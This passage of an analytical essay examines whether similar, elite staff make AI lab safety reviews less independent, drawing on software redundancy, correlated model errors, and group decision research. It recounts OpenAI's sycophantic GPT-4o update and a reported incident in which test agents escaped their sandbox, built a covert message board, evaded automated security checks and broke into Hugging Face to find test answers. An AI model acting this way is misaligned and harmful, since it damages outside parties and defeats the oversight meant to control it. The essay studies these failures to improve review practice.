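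Knight and Leveson's best argument was a replication by a NASA-led group that included one of their critics, John Kelly. The group analysed 20 programs from four universities and also found that failures were not independent, which makes it hard to attribute the result to one careless class. The critics' point about scale is fairer, since the longest program had about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson themselves said the result might not extend to other applications. They claimed only that N-version programming might be less reliable than calculations assuming independence implied, not that it was useless.

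The experiment suggests that five separate sign-offs at an elite lab may not be five independent checks. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so shared teachers can't be the whole explanation. Experience didn't prevent shared faults either. The most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several faults that also appeared in other programs.

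But the experiment didn't compare a similar group with a mixed one, so it can't show that elite homogeneity makes shared misses more common. If anything, it suggests that much of the correlation comes from the problem itself and would remain if labs hired differently. The students also had overlapping training. Some had degrees in biology or astronomy, but all had taken several computing courses, much like physicists who learn machine learning at a lab. A security engineer reviewing a biology test might differ from the rest of the team much more than these students differed from one another. The students were also writing programs, while a reviewer looks for faults in someone else's work, which may produce a different pattern of misses.

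### When the reviewers are AI models

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers, using the same specification. The agents made 69 attempts with 23 models in three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against about 115 expected by chance. Many of the faulty programs computed the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake, and changing the programming language didn't eliminate it.

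Redundancy still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three voting by majority. Most of the gain came from outvoting a few bad programs, one of which failed more than 10,000 times. Reviewers whose errors are correlated are therefore still useful, though less so than the same number of independent reviewers.

This matters for staffing because AI agents at the labs now review most of the work of other agents. If the models miss the same problems, adding more of them is a poor substitute for varied human reviewers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that they share many errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. *Do Large Language Models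 Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of them.

Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might hope. Kohli's nine models came from seven developers, but together they provided about as much information as two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to judge whether claims were true from the internal activity of open-weight models, then compared pairs of models. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of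 classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Differences in accuracy between pairs mattered more than whether the paired models came from the same family.

That result also bears on human teams, because a real reduction in correlation can make little practical difference there too. Under the two-reviewer formula, if two people each miss 30% of flaws, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces their joint misses from about 16.6% to 14.5%. Raising each person's catch rate from 70% to 75%, with the correlation still at 0.36, would reduce them to 13%. A lab with two reviewers might therefore gain more from training them than from choosing a less correlated pair. Correlation matters more in bigger teams, because the chance that everyone misses the same flaw quickly falls to almost zero as reviewers are added, but only if their misses are independent.

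Kim and colleagues also found that the more accurate models were, the more similar their errors were, even when the models came from different companies. Elite hires may likewise tend to miss the same problems. But AI models learn from heavily overlapping text, and it is unclear whether anything comparable makes the best human testers alike. In Kohli's data, panels of people were about twice as independent as panels of models.

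### Does diversity trump ability?

Hong and Page (2004) claimed in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* that a randomly chosen team can beat a team of the best individuals. This famous argument for varied teams also relies on the idea that the best performers resemble one another. Page explained in The University Record's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* that the best solvers may all approach a problem the same way and so do poorly as a group.

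In their theorem, a "problem solver" is a rule that takes a starting answer and returns one at least as good. A team works as a relay, with each member improving the current answer until nobody can improve it further. The main assumptions, which Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, spells out, are these:

- Everyone values answers in the same way, and exactly one answer is best.
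- No two answers have the same value. (Hong and Page left this out.)
- No solver makes an answer worse, and repeating the same solver's method achieves nothing more.
- Every solver, working alone, fails to reach the best answer from at least one starting point.
- For every answer short of the best, somebody in the pool can improve it.
- A single solver has the highest average performance.
- The pool contains unlimited copies of every solver.

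If these conditions hold, the theorem implies that, with probability one, there are group sizes for which a randomly drawn team outperforms an equally large team of the best individuals from a larger random draw.

Romaniega gives a small example. There are four possible answers, a, b, c and d, worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and three solvers.

| Starting answer | Solver 1 returns | Solver 2 returns | Solver 3 returns |
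|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | a | b |
| b | b | c | b |
| c | d | c | c |
| d | d | d | d |
| Average value reached | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Solver 1 is the best individual but gets stuck at b, and so would a hundred copies of it. Solver 2 can turn b into c, and Solver 1 can then turn c into d. Together they always find the best answer. Solver 3 is exactly as able as Solver 2 and also works differently from Solver 1, but it can't help Solver 1 because it gets stuck at b too. A colleague who works differently is therefore useful only if they can make progress where the others are stuck.

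Page named the result the "diversity trumps ability" theorem in his 2007 book, *The Difference*. On that basis, he advised that a firm choosing 200 employees from thousands of smart applicants should look for people who differ from one another rather than simply take the top scorers on a crude measure of ability.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both the theorem and the advice drawn from it. She showed that the theorem was false as originally stated, because it needs the assumption that no two answers tie, and argued that it is trivial once repaired. For example, if each face of a die represents a different solver, 50 rolls will almost certainly produce at least one copy of all six. Rolling 10,000 times and keeping the 50 best solvers will instead produce 50 copies of the single best one. The random team wins because it has that solver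 plus the other five. Real applicants don't come in identical copies, so the theorem doesn't apply to hiring.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which ten solvers picked at random from 6,840 did better than the ten best. Thompson reproduced that result but disputed that diversity explained it. Teams built to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure did worse than the median random team, which suggested to Thompson that randomness was responsible.

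Romaniega proved the core of the result in a few lines, without using copies of solvers or probability. The assumptions already guarantee that the whole pool can always find the best answer and that no individual can. Romaniega found that the theorem can fail if two solvers tie for best. Under assumptions that Romaniega considers more realistic, such as having no copies, ability beats diversity. That conclusion depends just as much on its assumptions, so it is no better a basis for a general hiring rule.

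Romaniega cites defenses of Hong and Page against Thompson by Kuehn (2017) and Singer (2019). Both concentrate on the simulation, and Singer argued that diversity does explain the random teams' success there. Other papers examine when diversity matters. According to *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, random teams tend to be more varied than expert teams when a problem has many places to get stuck and many possible methods. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that earlier research found diversity more important when people estimate a quantity, and ability more important in hard technical problems. Reviewing a safety test involves some estimation and some hard technical work. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated the models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that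 these models can't reliably show when.

The critics are right about the theorem, and it doesn't prove that a lab ought to hire for diversity. Page's advice could still be good, but it would need other support, such as field evidence on real teams.

### What the mathematics licenses

The mathematics supports judging a new reviewer by the flaws they would catch that the current team misses, rather than by overall score alone. A very able candidate may add little by that standard, and a weaker one may add a lot. But the mathematics gives no reason to prefer a less able candidate who would miss the same flaws as the team, however unusual their background. It also can't show whether any particular lab is too homogeneous, because that depends on correlations the lab would have to measure.

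A lab could estimate how often reviewers miss the same flaws by planting known flaws in test reports, having people review the reports separately and recording who missed what. The trial would need many flaws. At a joint miss rate of 4.9%, a trial with 20 planted flaws would produce about one that everyone missed, and more than a third of such trials would produce none. Even with 330 maths problems, Chen's estimate of 5.2% had a range of 3% to 8%. Error rates and pairwise correlations need less data, and Kohli's estimate of how many independent votes a panel was worth stabilised after about 200 items. For a small trial, it may be more useful to take the flaws that most of the team missed and count how many each candidate for the next seat caught.

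Using past incidents takes less work than planting flaws, but it underestimates how many flaws the experts miss together. A lab's records contain only the flaws that somebody eventually found, not the ones everyone is still missing. Planted flaws have a milder version of the same problem if the team's own members design them, since they can only plant flaws they can think of. Someone from outside the team should write at least some of them.

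## Check whether a team of top performers shares what it knows and uses objections

A team can miss a flaw that one reviewer noticed, because the reviewer doesn't mention it in the meeting, or mentions it once and drops it when nobody responds. Psychologists have studied these failures for about fifty years, mostly with students and historical cases. The evidence is much stronger for some common worries about elite teams than for others.

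### Groupthink

The best-known account of these failures is psychologist Irving Janis's 1972 theory of groupthink. In groupthink, members of a close-knit group want to agree so much that they stop judging the alternatives realistically. Janis drew the idea from American policy disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the failure to prepare for an attack on Pearl Harbor. He contrasted these with two decisions that went well, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis.

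*Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022) sets out Janis's theory as a chain of causes before criticizing it. The chain starts with cohesion, which Janis thought necessary but not sufficient. The group must also have structural faults, such as isolation from outsiders, a leader who isn't impartial, no methodical procedure, or members with the same background and ideology. Stress from threats or recent failures makes things worse. Members then censor themselves, pressure dissenters and imagine that everyone agrees. As a result, the group considers few options, ignores risks and makes no backup plan.

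A frontier lab racing its rivals fits much of this description, but so would many busy organisations. The theory as a whole has also done poorly in tests. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) called the evidence "at best, mixed". Aldag reports that Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions in an experiment published in 2000, which supported two and found significant effects in the opposite direction for seven.

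The evidence that cohesion causes groupthink is especially weak. Aldag cites research in which more cohesive groups censored themselves less and dissented more. A 1984 laboratory experiment, also titled *Groupthink*, gave Janis some support, since highly cohesive groups tended to make the poorest decisions if they also lacked adequate procedures. But that result appeared only after the researchers redefined which groups counted as cohesive. This helps Amodei's argument about talented people who trust one another, because trust doesn't seem to silence people by itself.

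*Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Esser's 1998 review of groupthink research, finds stronger evidence for structural faults as causes of groupthink. In 1992, Tetlock and colleagues compared ten historical decisions and found that faulty structure and procedure predicted a push for agreement, while cohesion and a stressful situation hardly did. In 1989, McCauley reexamined Janis's cases and concluded that the best predictors of groupthink were isolation, a leader who promotes one option, and homogeneity.

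Homogeneity is the most important predictor for elite hiring, but McCauley's conclusion rests on eight famous decisions whose outcomes were already known. Groups can also fail without homogeneity. Esser found all of Janis's other conditions in the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

McCauley also distinguished people who privately agree with their group from people who only go along in public. Of the six decisions McCauley attributed to groupthink, four involved private agreement and two involved public compliance. Public compliance may be more likely in less homogeneous groups. If so, protecting people who speak up would help a mixed team more than a uniform one, whose members aren't holding anything back.

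Procedure is probably the easiest of these conditions for a lab to change. Esser describes a study by Neck and Moorhead of the jury in the trial of the carmaker John DeLorean. They found five of the conditions for groupthink but none of its symptoms, and credited this mostly to the jury's methodical way of working.

### How a group loses facts its members hold

The two testers in the Thursday release example, who each held half of the warning, faced a hidden profile. Garold Stasser and William Titus published the classic experiment on such problems in 1985. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) describes that experiment.

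Stasser and Titus asked groups of four to choose the best of several options. In some groups every member read all the facts, and 83% of those groups chose correctly. In the rest, the researchers gave some facts to everyone and divided the others among the members, so each group still had all the information it needed. What each member read made a worse option look best, and the members had to pool their facts to see which option was right. Only 18% of these groups chose correctly. Other researchers have since replicated the result several times.

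Facts that everyone knows come up more often partly because more people can raise them. Suppose each of six reviewers has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only one of them knows will come up 30% of the time, while a fact that all six know will come up 88% of the time (1 − 0.7⁶). The gap grows with the number of people in the meeting, and it exists even if nobody is shy about speaking.

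People make this worse by repeating facts that everyone already knew more often than new ones, and by favouring facts that support the option they already prefer. Groups may also bargain over the preferences members started with instead of discussing the facts. In a hidden profile, those preferences are usually wrong because each member has seen a misleading selection of the evidence.

### Does it help to disagree beforehand?

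Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to draw out the missing facts. In some groups, all four members received information favouring the same wrong option. In others, the information favoured one wrong option for two members and a different wrong option for the other two. The divided groups did no better, with 12% finding the right answer compared with 24% of the other groups.

Two decades later, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tried again with a cleaner design. They asked 135 groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Each candidate had ten attributes, such as the ability to concentrate for long periods or a reputation as a know-it-all.

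| Candidate | Full file | What each member saw |
|---|---|---|
| C (the best) | 7 good, 3 bad | 3 good, 3 bad |
| A, B and D | 4 good, 6 bad | 4 good, 2 bad |

To make C look ordinary, the researchers showed all three members C's bad points and divided six of the seven good ones among them. They showed everyone the other candidates' good points and divided up the bad ones. In earlier trials, 87% of students who read the full file chose C, compared with 11% of students who read one member's portion.

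In the experiment, students studied their own sheets for 25 minutes, recorded which candidate they preferred and handed the sheets back. The researchers used these preferences to form groups, so they could control who disagreed with whom. They told each group that its members held some unique facts and that one candidate was clearly the best. Each group had to choose a candidate unanimously.

| Before the discussion | Groups | Chose C |
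|---|---|---|
| Everyone had read the full file | 19 | 100% |
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred C | 42 | 62% |

It made no difference to the success rate whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three preferred different candidates.

Disagreement helped even when everyone was wrong, because it produced a fuller discussion. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and brought up 71% of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for unanimous groups. A student who prefers A to B has to explain what is wrong with B, and once a group is comparing candidates properly, it is more likely to consider C. Four of the unanimous groups mentioned no facts about C. In one of them, the members stated their preferences, found that they agreed and ended the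 discussion.

Groups that disagreed were also less likely to keep repeating familiar facts or facts that supported the speaker's view. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think this mattered too, because more intense discussion alone did not significantly improve decisions in several earlier studies. Telling a review team to hold longer meetings may therefore achieve little.

The evidence that disagreement alone helps is weaker than the percentages suggest. If one more of the 28 unanimous groups had chosen C, the gap between 7% and 26% would have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Nearly three-quarters of the groups that disagreed but had no supporter of C still got it wrong. The evidence is stronger that it helps to have one person who already favours the right answer. These students couldn't prove their case from their own sheets, and neither of their partners agreed with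 them at the start, yet most of their groups chose C.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest two reasons why Stasser and Titus found no benefit from disagreement. First, there may have been too little disagreement to have a measurable effect. Stasser and Titus gave participants facts meant to make them disagree, but many drew other conclusions, and at most 15 of the 57 groups had the intended mix of preferences. Second, the groups were meant to split two against two, which may work differently from a split with a lone dissenter, perhaps because everyone in an even split has an ally and less reason to reconsider. The first explanation seems better, since too little disagreement would have weakened any effect.

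The evidence for lone dissenters is mixed. In *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups* (Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2001), groups of three chose a professor from three candidates. A lone dissenter led groups to consider more of the facts that only one member knew, but just 5% of those groups chose correctly, compared with none of the unanimous groups. Half the groups chose correctly when each member initially favoured a different candidate, but with only three candidates, one member of each of those groups must have favoured the right one from the start.

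### From hiring a pilot to releasing a model

These experiments varied what people concluded before a meeting, not how similar their backgrounds were. Hiring people with similar elite backgrounds would cause this harm only if it led reviewers to agree before they met, which is plausible. Based on the trial results, three students picked at random would all have preferred the same wrong candidate only about 8% of the time, so the researchers had to assemble unanimous groups deliberately. A lab whose testers all learned the same customs could end up with such groups without intending to.

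A real review differs from the experiment in ways that could make sharing information easier or harder. The students had to rely on memory, while a lab's reviewers can reopen the test report or run the test again. But the students knew that a right answer existed and that each of them had some of the information needed to find it, which nobody tells a release team. The students also worked without a manager in the room or a launch date.

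Ability probably helps less with sharing knowledge across a team than with spotting a flaw alone. Even a brilliant tester can't supply a fact they have never heard, although they might be quicker to ask for it.

### Can a lab appoint a dissenter?

If everyone on a review team agrees, assigning someone to argue the other side may help less than bringing in someone who actually disagrees. In an experiment reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), people heard either from a minority who believed what they were saying or from a devil's advocate. Listeners knew that the advocate believed the assigned position, knew that the advocate disbelieved it, or didn't know the advocate's own view. The authentic minority prompted more and better solutions than any of the three kinds of advocate. An earlier study had found that devil's advocates mainly led people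 to think of more support for what they already believed.

The advocate who believed the assigned position also did worse than the authentic dissenter, which is odd because both held the same view. Asking someone to play a part may weaken what they say, perhaps because listeners can't tell which arguments are sincere. So a manager who knows that an engineer has doubts about a release should probably just ask for them, because announcing that the engineer will "play devil's advocate" gives everyone else a reason to discount the doubts.

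Assigning a devil's advocate can still be better than nothing. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) found that groups using devil's advocacy made better decisions on a hidden profile than groups that talked freely. The groups with devil's advocacy also had more personal friction, which could make a good decision harder to carry out. Waddell and colleagues recommend the technique only for teams with strong norms of critical thinking, and caution that it may help less when the right answer is better hidden. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two older reviews that also found such techniques improve group decisions, although the benefit may come from the added structure rather than the disagreement.

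These findings are compatible, because Nemeth and colleagues compared devil's advocates with genuine dissenters, while Waddell and colleagues compared having a devil's advocate with having none. The two teams also measured different outcomes, and a group that produces more and better solutions doesn't necessarily make the right choice. Together, the findings suggest that a lab should assign a critic when nobody objects, but shouldn't treat that critic as a replacement for people who would object unprompted.

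Unlike the students, an assigned critic at a lab can also collect new evidence. Someone whose job is to attack the biology test could rerun it with fifty tries per question. If the score jumps, the critic's sincerity no longer matters. A well-equipped red team (people paid to attack a system or plan) is therefore more promising than a colleague who argues the other side for ten minutes at the end of a meeting.

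### Arguments can also do damage

Research on conflict in working teams gives little support for the idea that labs should encourage more arguments. Researchers distinguish four kinds of conflict. Task conflict is disagreement about the work itself, relationship conflict is personal, process conflict is about how to do the work, and status conflict is about who ranks above whom. Many researchers hoped task conflict would turn out to be healthy.

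Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have found different links between conflict and team performance. In 2003, De Dreu and Weingart combined 25 studies and found a correlation of −0.23 between task conflict and team performance. In 2012, de Wit and colleagues combined 95 studies and found a correlation of −0.01, effectively zero. *The paradox of team conflict revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun, 2025) found that all four kinds of conflict are associated with worse performance. But the results for task and relationship conflict varied a lot between settings, so the average is little help in predicting how conflict will affect a particular team.

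This correlation may not count against dissent, because it can't show whether arguments make teams fail or failing teams argue more. "Performance" also usually covers far more than catching errors. A team that delays a launch to fix a test might score badly on speed even if it made the right decision. Conflict is also different from a difference of opinion before a meeting. The student groups that did well started out disagreeing but had to reach agreement, and most did so within 45 minutes.

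A lab can reasonably aim for people to bring different views and settle their disagreements on the evidence. Constant argument isn't a sign of this, since it may mean that the same objection keeps coming back because nobody has resolved it, or that people are really arguing about who is in charge.

### Do stars fight over status?

Status competition is the main reason to expect trouble from a team of only top performers. It is almost the opposite of groupthink, in which people agree too quickly. A lab could have both problems if its researchers fight over credit and computing time but share every assumption about how to test a model.

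Groysberg, Polzer and Elfenbein (2011) looked for this effect among Wall Street analysts who research company shares in *Too Many Cooks Spoil the Broth*. They defined stars as analysts who appeared in the annual rankings of *Institutional Investor*, a magazine that polls investors. They used rankings from 1996 to 2001 and judged the analysts' departments partly by a survey of 3,000 clients, according to strategy+business' *The Diminishing Returns of All-star Teams*.

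Groysberg and colleagues found that having more star analysts improved a department's results up to a point and then made them worse, even after accounting for individual performance. Ratings fell once stars made up more than 44.6% of the analysts at prestigious firms such as Morgan Stanley, or more than 70% at firms with less well-regarded analysts. The pattern was especially strong where stars clustered in a few industry sectors, which the researchers think reflects poor cooperation between people with similar expertise.

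That last result comes closest in this research to testing ability and likeness together. If it applied to AI labs, a lab would do better to spread its stars across different specialties than to put ten of them on the same problem. But a poll determined who counted as a star, and the measure of success also included clients' opinions. That kind of status may not be much like skill at testing models. IESE Insight, describing other research into the same profession, reports that hiring stars tends to help when a reputation rests on objective quality and to hurt when status is more subjective.

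The Wall Street data also can't show what happened inside the meetings. *Failure at the Top* (Hildreth and Anderson, 2016) gives a closer look through experiments on people with power. Stanford Social Innovation Review describes one with 158 managers from a large health-care company. The researchers put managers of similar rank into small groups and had them role-play choosing a chief financial officer. Groups of senior executives found it harder to agree, fought more over status and were more aggressive than groups of lower-ranking managers.

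A senior executive differs from a middle manager in many ways besides power, so Hildreth and Anderson also assigned power at random. They paired up students and put one in charge of the other for five minutes while they built a tower from toothpicks and sweets. Then they formed groups of three from students who had held the same position and asked them to invent an organisation. The groups of former bosses were less creative, less focused and less likely to share information than the other groups. Students who had been in charge did better than the others when they worked alone, according to Government Executive's *Powerful People are Terrible at Making Decisions Together*, so the problem came from putting them together.

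Sharing less information makes hidden profiles harder to solve, which is a concern for a committee of senior researchers. Trouble reaching agreement is harder to interpret. If a lab needs a consensus before it releases a model, a deadlock delays the release, which may be safer. But if the chief executive decides when the experts can't agree, a deadlock removes the experts from the decision.

These experiments also study power rather than ability, so they apply better to the meeting where executives decide on a release than to the six testers who wrote the report. Many of a lab's technical staff are highly selected but manage nobody, and they may not be used to getting their way.

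### The dispute over "too much talent"

Swaab, Schaerer and colleagues (2014), in *The too-much-talent effect*, argued that adding top players to a sports team eventually makes it worse if its members depend on one another. They reported the effect in football and basketball, where players have to coordinate, but not in baseball, where they mostly perform separately. They blamed status conflict for the decline.

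For football, they measured the share of each national squad that played for one of the world's richest clubs and compared it with the team's FIFA ranking points. For basketball, they used ten seasons of the American professional league, the NBA, and counted players in the top third of the league as top talent. They then fitted a quadratic curve to the data:

performance = b₀ + b₁x + b₂x²

Here x is the share of top players. If b₁ is positive and b₂ is negative, the curve rises to a peak at x = −b₁/(2b₂) and then falls. In football, leaving out other factors, they estimated b₁ at 5.95 and b₂ at −4.98, which puts the peak at about 60% top players. (They modelled the logarithm of performance, which doesn't move the peak.) But the average squad had only 7% top players, so very few teams can have been near the part of the curve where adding top players supposedly lowers performance.

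Nelson and Simonsohn challenged the method on their blog, Data Colada, within weeks of publication. Simonsohn (2025) explains the problem using a different study in a later post, *Bending Over Backwards*. A quadratic curve can't rise and then stay flat. If the data climb steeply and then level off, the best-fitting quadratic has to bend downwards at the far end, even if nothing declines there. Simonsohn proposes splitting the data at a breakpoint and fitting two straight lines instead. By this test, talent counts as harmful only if the second line clearly slopes down.

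Swaab and colleagues responded with new analyses and conceded that their strongest claim "may not be as robust as we initially thought". The statistician Gelman (2016) quotes that concession in *Should this paper in Psychological Science be retracted?* and argues that it is too mild. He points out that the decline was no longer significant with the main measure of talent, only with a different one. The data fitted a plateau as well as a decline, and a plateau is roughly what ordinary people in Swaab and colleagues' own surveys had expected.

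Gula, Vaci and colleagues (2021), in *Never Too Much*, then reran the basketball analysis. In the original ten seasons, only 27 of 297 results lay beyond the supposed peak, and the second straight line was flat. In a larger set they collected, with 64 seasons and 1,417 results, the quadratic curve again turned down, but only 13 results lay beyond the peak and the second line sloped significantly upwards. Better players kept improving their teams, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Poorer coordination between players was supposed to explain the effect, but Gula and colleagues found little sign of that either.

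The critics have the stronger argument, so basketball isn't good evidence that a lab can hire too many good people. The Wall Street turning points are somewhat suspect too, since a figure as exact as 44.6% presumably also comes from a fitted curve. But the basketball data can't rule out problems on a team made up entirely of stars, because the highest share of top players in the 64 seasons was 67%. A lab as talent-dense as it claims to be would have a higher share than that.

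Both sides accept that each additional top performer adds less to a team, which still matters for staffing. If the tenth would add little, the lab loses little by instead hiring someone who knows something the other nine don't.

### What to look for in a lab's reviews

An observer with access to a lab should first find out whether reviewers record their views before they discuss them. Each reviewer could write down whether to release the model, how confident they are, and one relevant fact that the others may not know. The notes have to stay private until everyone has finished, so comments in a shared document don't count, because the second reviewer has usually read the first one's. Stanford Social Innovation Review reports similar advice from the management professor Nathanael Fast, that members should do some work alone before a group meets, though it notes that this is untested.

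Writing views down shows whether a team disagreed, but it does not create disagreement. Every group in the pilot experiment did it, including the unanimous ones that nearly always failed. With notes from the last 20 reviews, an observer could count how many began with a split and how many ended with a different view from the one the majority started with. If the outcome always matched the majority's first view, the meetings may be a formality. But 20 reviews is a small sample. A team that changed its mind in 10% of reviews would still show no changes in 20 about 12% of the time, and in many reviews there may have been nothing to find.

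Minutes or a recording will show how often somebody raises a fact that nobody else knew, and whether anyone follows it up. It is a bad sign if reviewers mostly repeat the summary at the top of the test report. Speaking order also matters, given McCauley's finding about leaders who promote one option. If the person responsible for the launch date gives an opinion first, later agreement is weak evidence.

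Objections are also informative if the observer checks who made them. If the same assigned critic raises every objection, the team may have little disagreement of its own. Good records would show what test or argument settled each objection. A lab that counts objections and rewards a high number will probably get many trivial ones.

Status competition has different signs. Adam Galinsky, one of Swaab's co-authors, told Columbia Business School that a team may have too many stars when several people compete for the same tasks while less visible work goes undone. The underlying statistics are shaky, but the advice is still sensible. At a lab, the neglected work might be maintaining the test software or reading the transcripts that a monitor has flagged. An observer can check how long such jobs have been waiting and whether senior people ever do them.

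A lab could also test its teams by running a hidden profile exercise. It would write a realistic file based on an old release decision, include a serious flaw, and divide the evidence so that no reviewer could see the flaw alone. A second team would get the complete file, because if that team also misses the flaw, the problem is detection rather than sharing. The lab would need to run the exercise with several teams to get meaningful results, and to disguise it well, because reviewers who know they are in a drill will ask each other what evidence they have.

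## Read the record: who noticed, who spoke and what changed

Someone who can't sit in on a lab's reviews can still study its history. For each incident, the useful facts are when somebody first noticed the problem, when they told a person able to act, and when that person acted. A long delay before anyone noticed suggests a blind spot, while a long delay afterwards suggests that staff kept quiet or that managers didn't listen. Two incidents at OpenAI have unusually full records, mostly because the company published its own accounts, which are candid in places but include only what OpenAI chose to share.

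### The update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the update made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained the failure in May in a post titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

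OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which the company gave a small share of users the new model and compared their reactions with other users'. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody named sycophancy as the problem. Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no test in the release process measured it.

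Managers trusted good numbers over some testers' unease, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision. The numbers were less reassuring than they seemed because the company had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like a model that agrees with them, so an A/B test of what users liked was poorly suited to catching a fault that came from giving users what they liked.

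The testers noticed part of the problem and raised it, but OpenAI overruled them. Someone who had studied manipulation or treated patients might have identified the fault sooner and made a stronger case, but OpenAI hasn't published the testers' backgrounds. Afterwards, the company promised to block launches over behaviour problems even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. This is a sensible change because it lets an objector prevail without quantitative evidence, though outsiders can't easily tell how often anyone has used it.

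### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test. Most of the following dates come from OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date (2026) | Who noticed what | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July problems did not know about the message board |
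| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken over an internal service | Staff took it offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face detected an intrusion | It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July |
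| 17 July | OpenAI learned of the intrusion | As a customer, it asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to investigate | Staff stopped the tests and linked the agents to Hugging Face |

OpenAI's staff were the first to see the agents misbehave, more than six weeks before the break-in. Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI realised this about eight weeks after its staff first saw the agents misbehave.

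Part of the failure looks like a hidden profile. The team in May knew that agents were leaving one another messages and getting online, while the responders in July knew that agents had taken over a service. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of the July response didn't know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Their repairs accidentally wiped the board, but the agents built another within about a day after testing resumed.

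The decision on 27 June was a different kind of mistake, because the responders knew about the message board and let the test continue. A hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so they may have taken the activity as a sign that the test was working. Someone from outside the security field might have been less willing to let it continue. This is a guess, since OpenAI hasn't explained the responders' reasoning.

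Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, reports that two employees had also emailed top executives a more general warning months earlier. They were worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said that no extra security measures followed. The executives answered the objection but put the schedule first, so "ignored" isn't quite the right word. The New York Times also carried OpenAI's response that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

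OpenAI began stopping the tests almost as soon as it investigated the 19 July alert, and on 25 July it halted all training and use of the research model mainly responsible for the break-in. It also promised stricter sandboxes, more monitoring and a central process for handling incidents. In September, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company was introducing a new way for staff to report safety issues internally. So in May, the team that saw the message board may not have had an obvious place to report it.

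### Did similar staff cause these failures?

In both incidents, somebody inside OpenAI noticed something, and the worst failures came later. Neither incident therefore fits the simplest version of the blind-spot hypothesis, in which everyone misses the same flaw.

But hindsight makes this pattern look stronger than it is. In a company with thousands of employees, investigators who search for early warnings will nearly always find some, and they rarely search after a test that went fine. As a hypothetical example, suppose on-call staff handle 50 similar alerts a month and one is serious. A responder who always lets the test continue will be right 49 times, but only the serious case will appear in a public report. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, but an assessor would also need to know how many similar alerts staff had dismissed correctly.

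Similarity among staff could still have contributed to the later failures. Managers who all trust A/B tests may discount a tester's unease, and responders who are all used to strange behaviour in hacking tests may let it pass without investigating. But the backgrounds of the people who made these decisions aren't public, and a deadline explains the executives' reply to the emails at least as well.

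Hugging Face catching the break-in first isn't good evidence for hiring people from different backgrounds either. Its staff noticed because the agents were on its servers, which gave them a different view of the problem whatever their training. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, also concluded that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but made less effort to avoid humans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. More people reading the logs might therefore have helped, even if they all had the same training.

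### Staff who left

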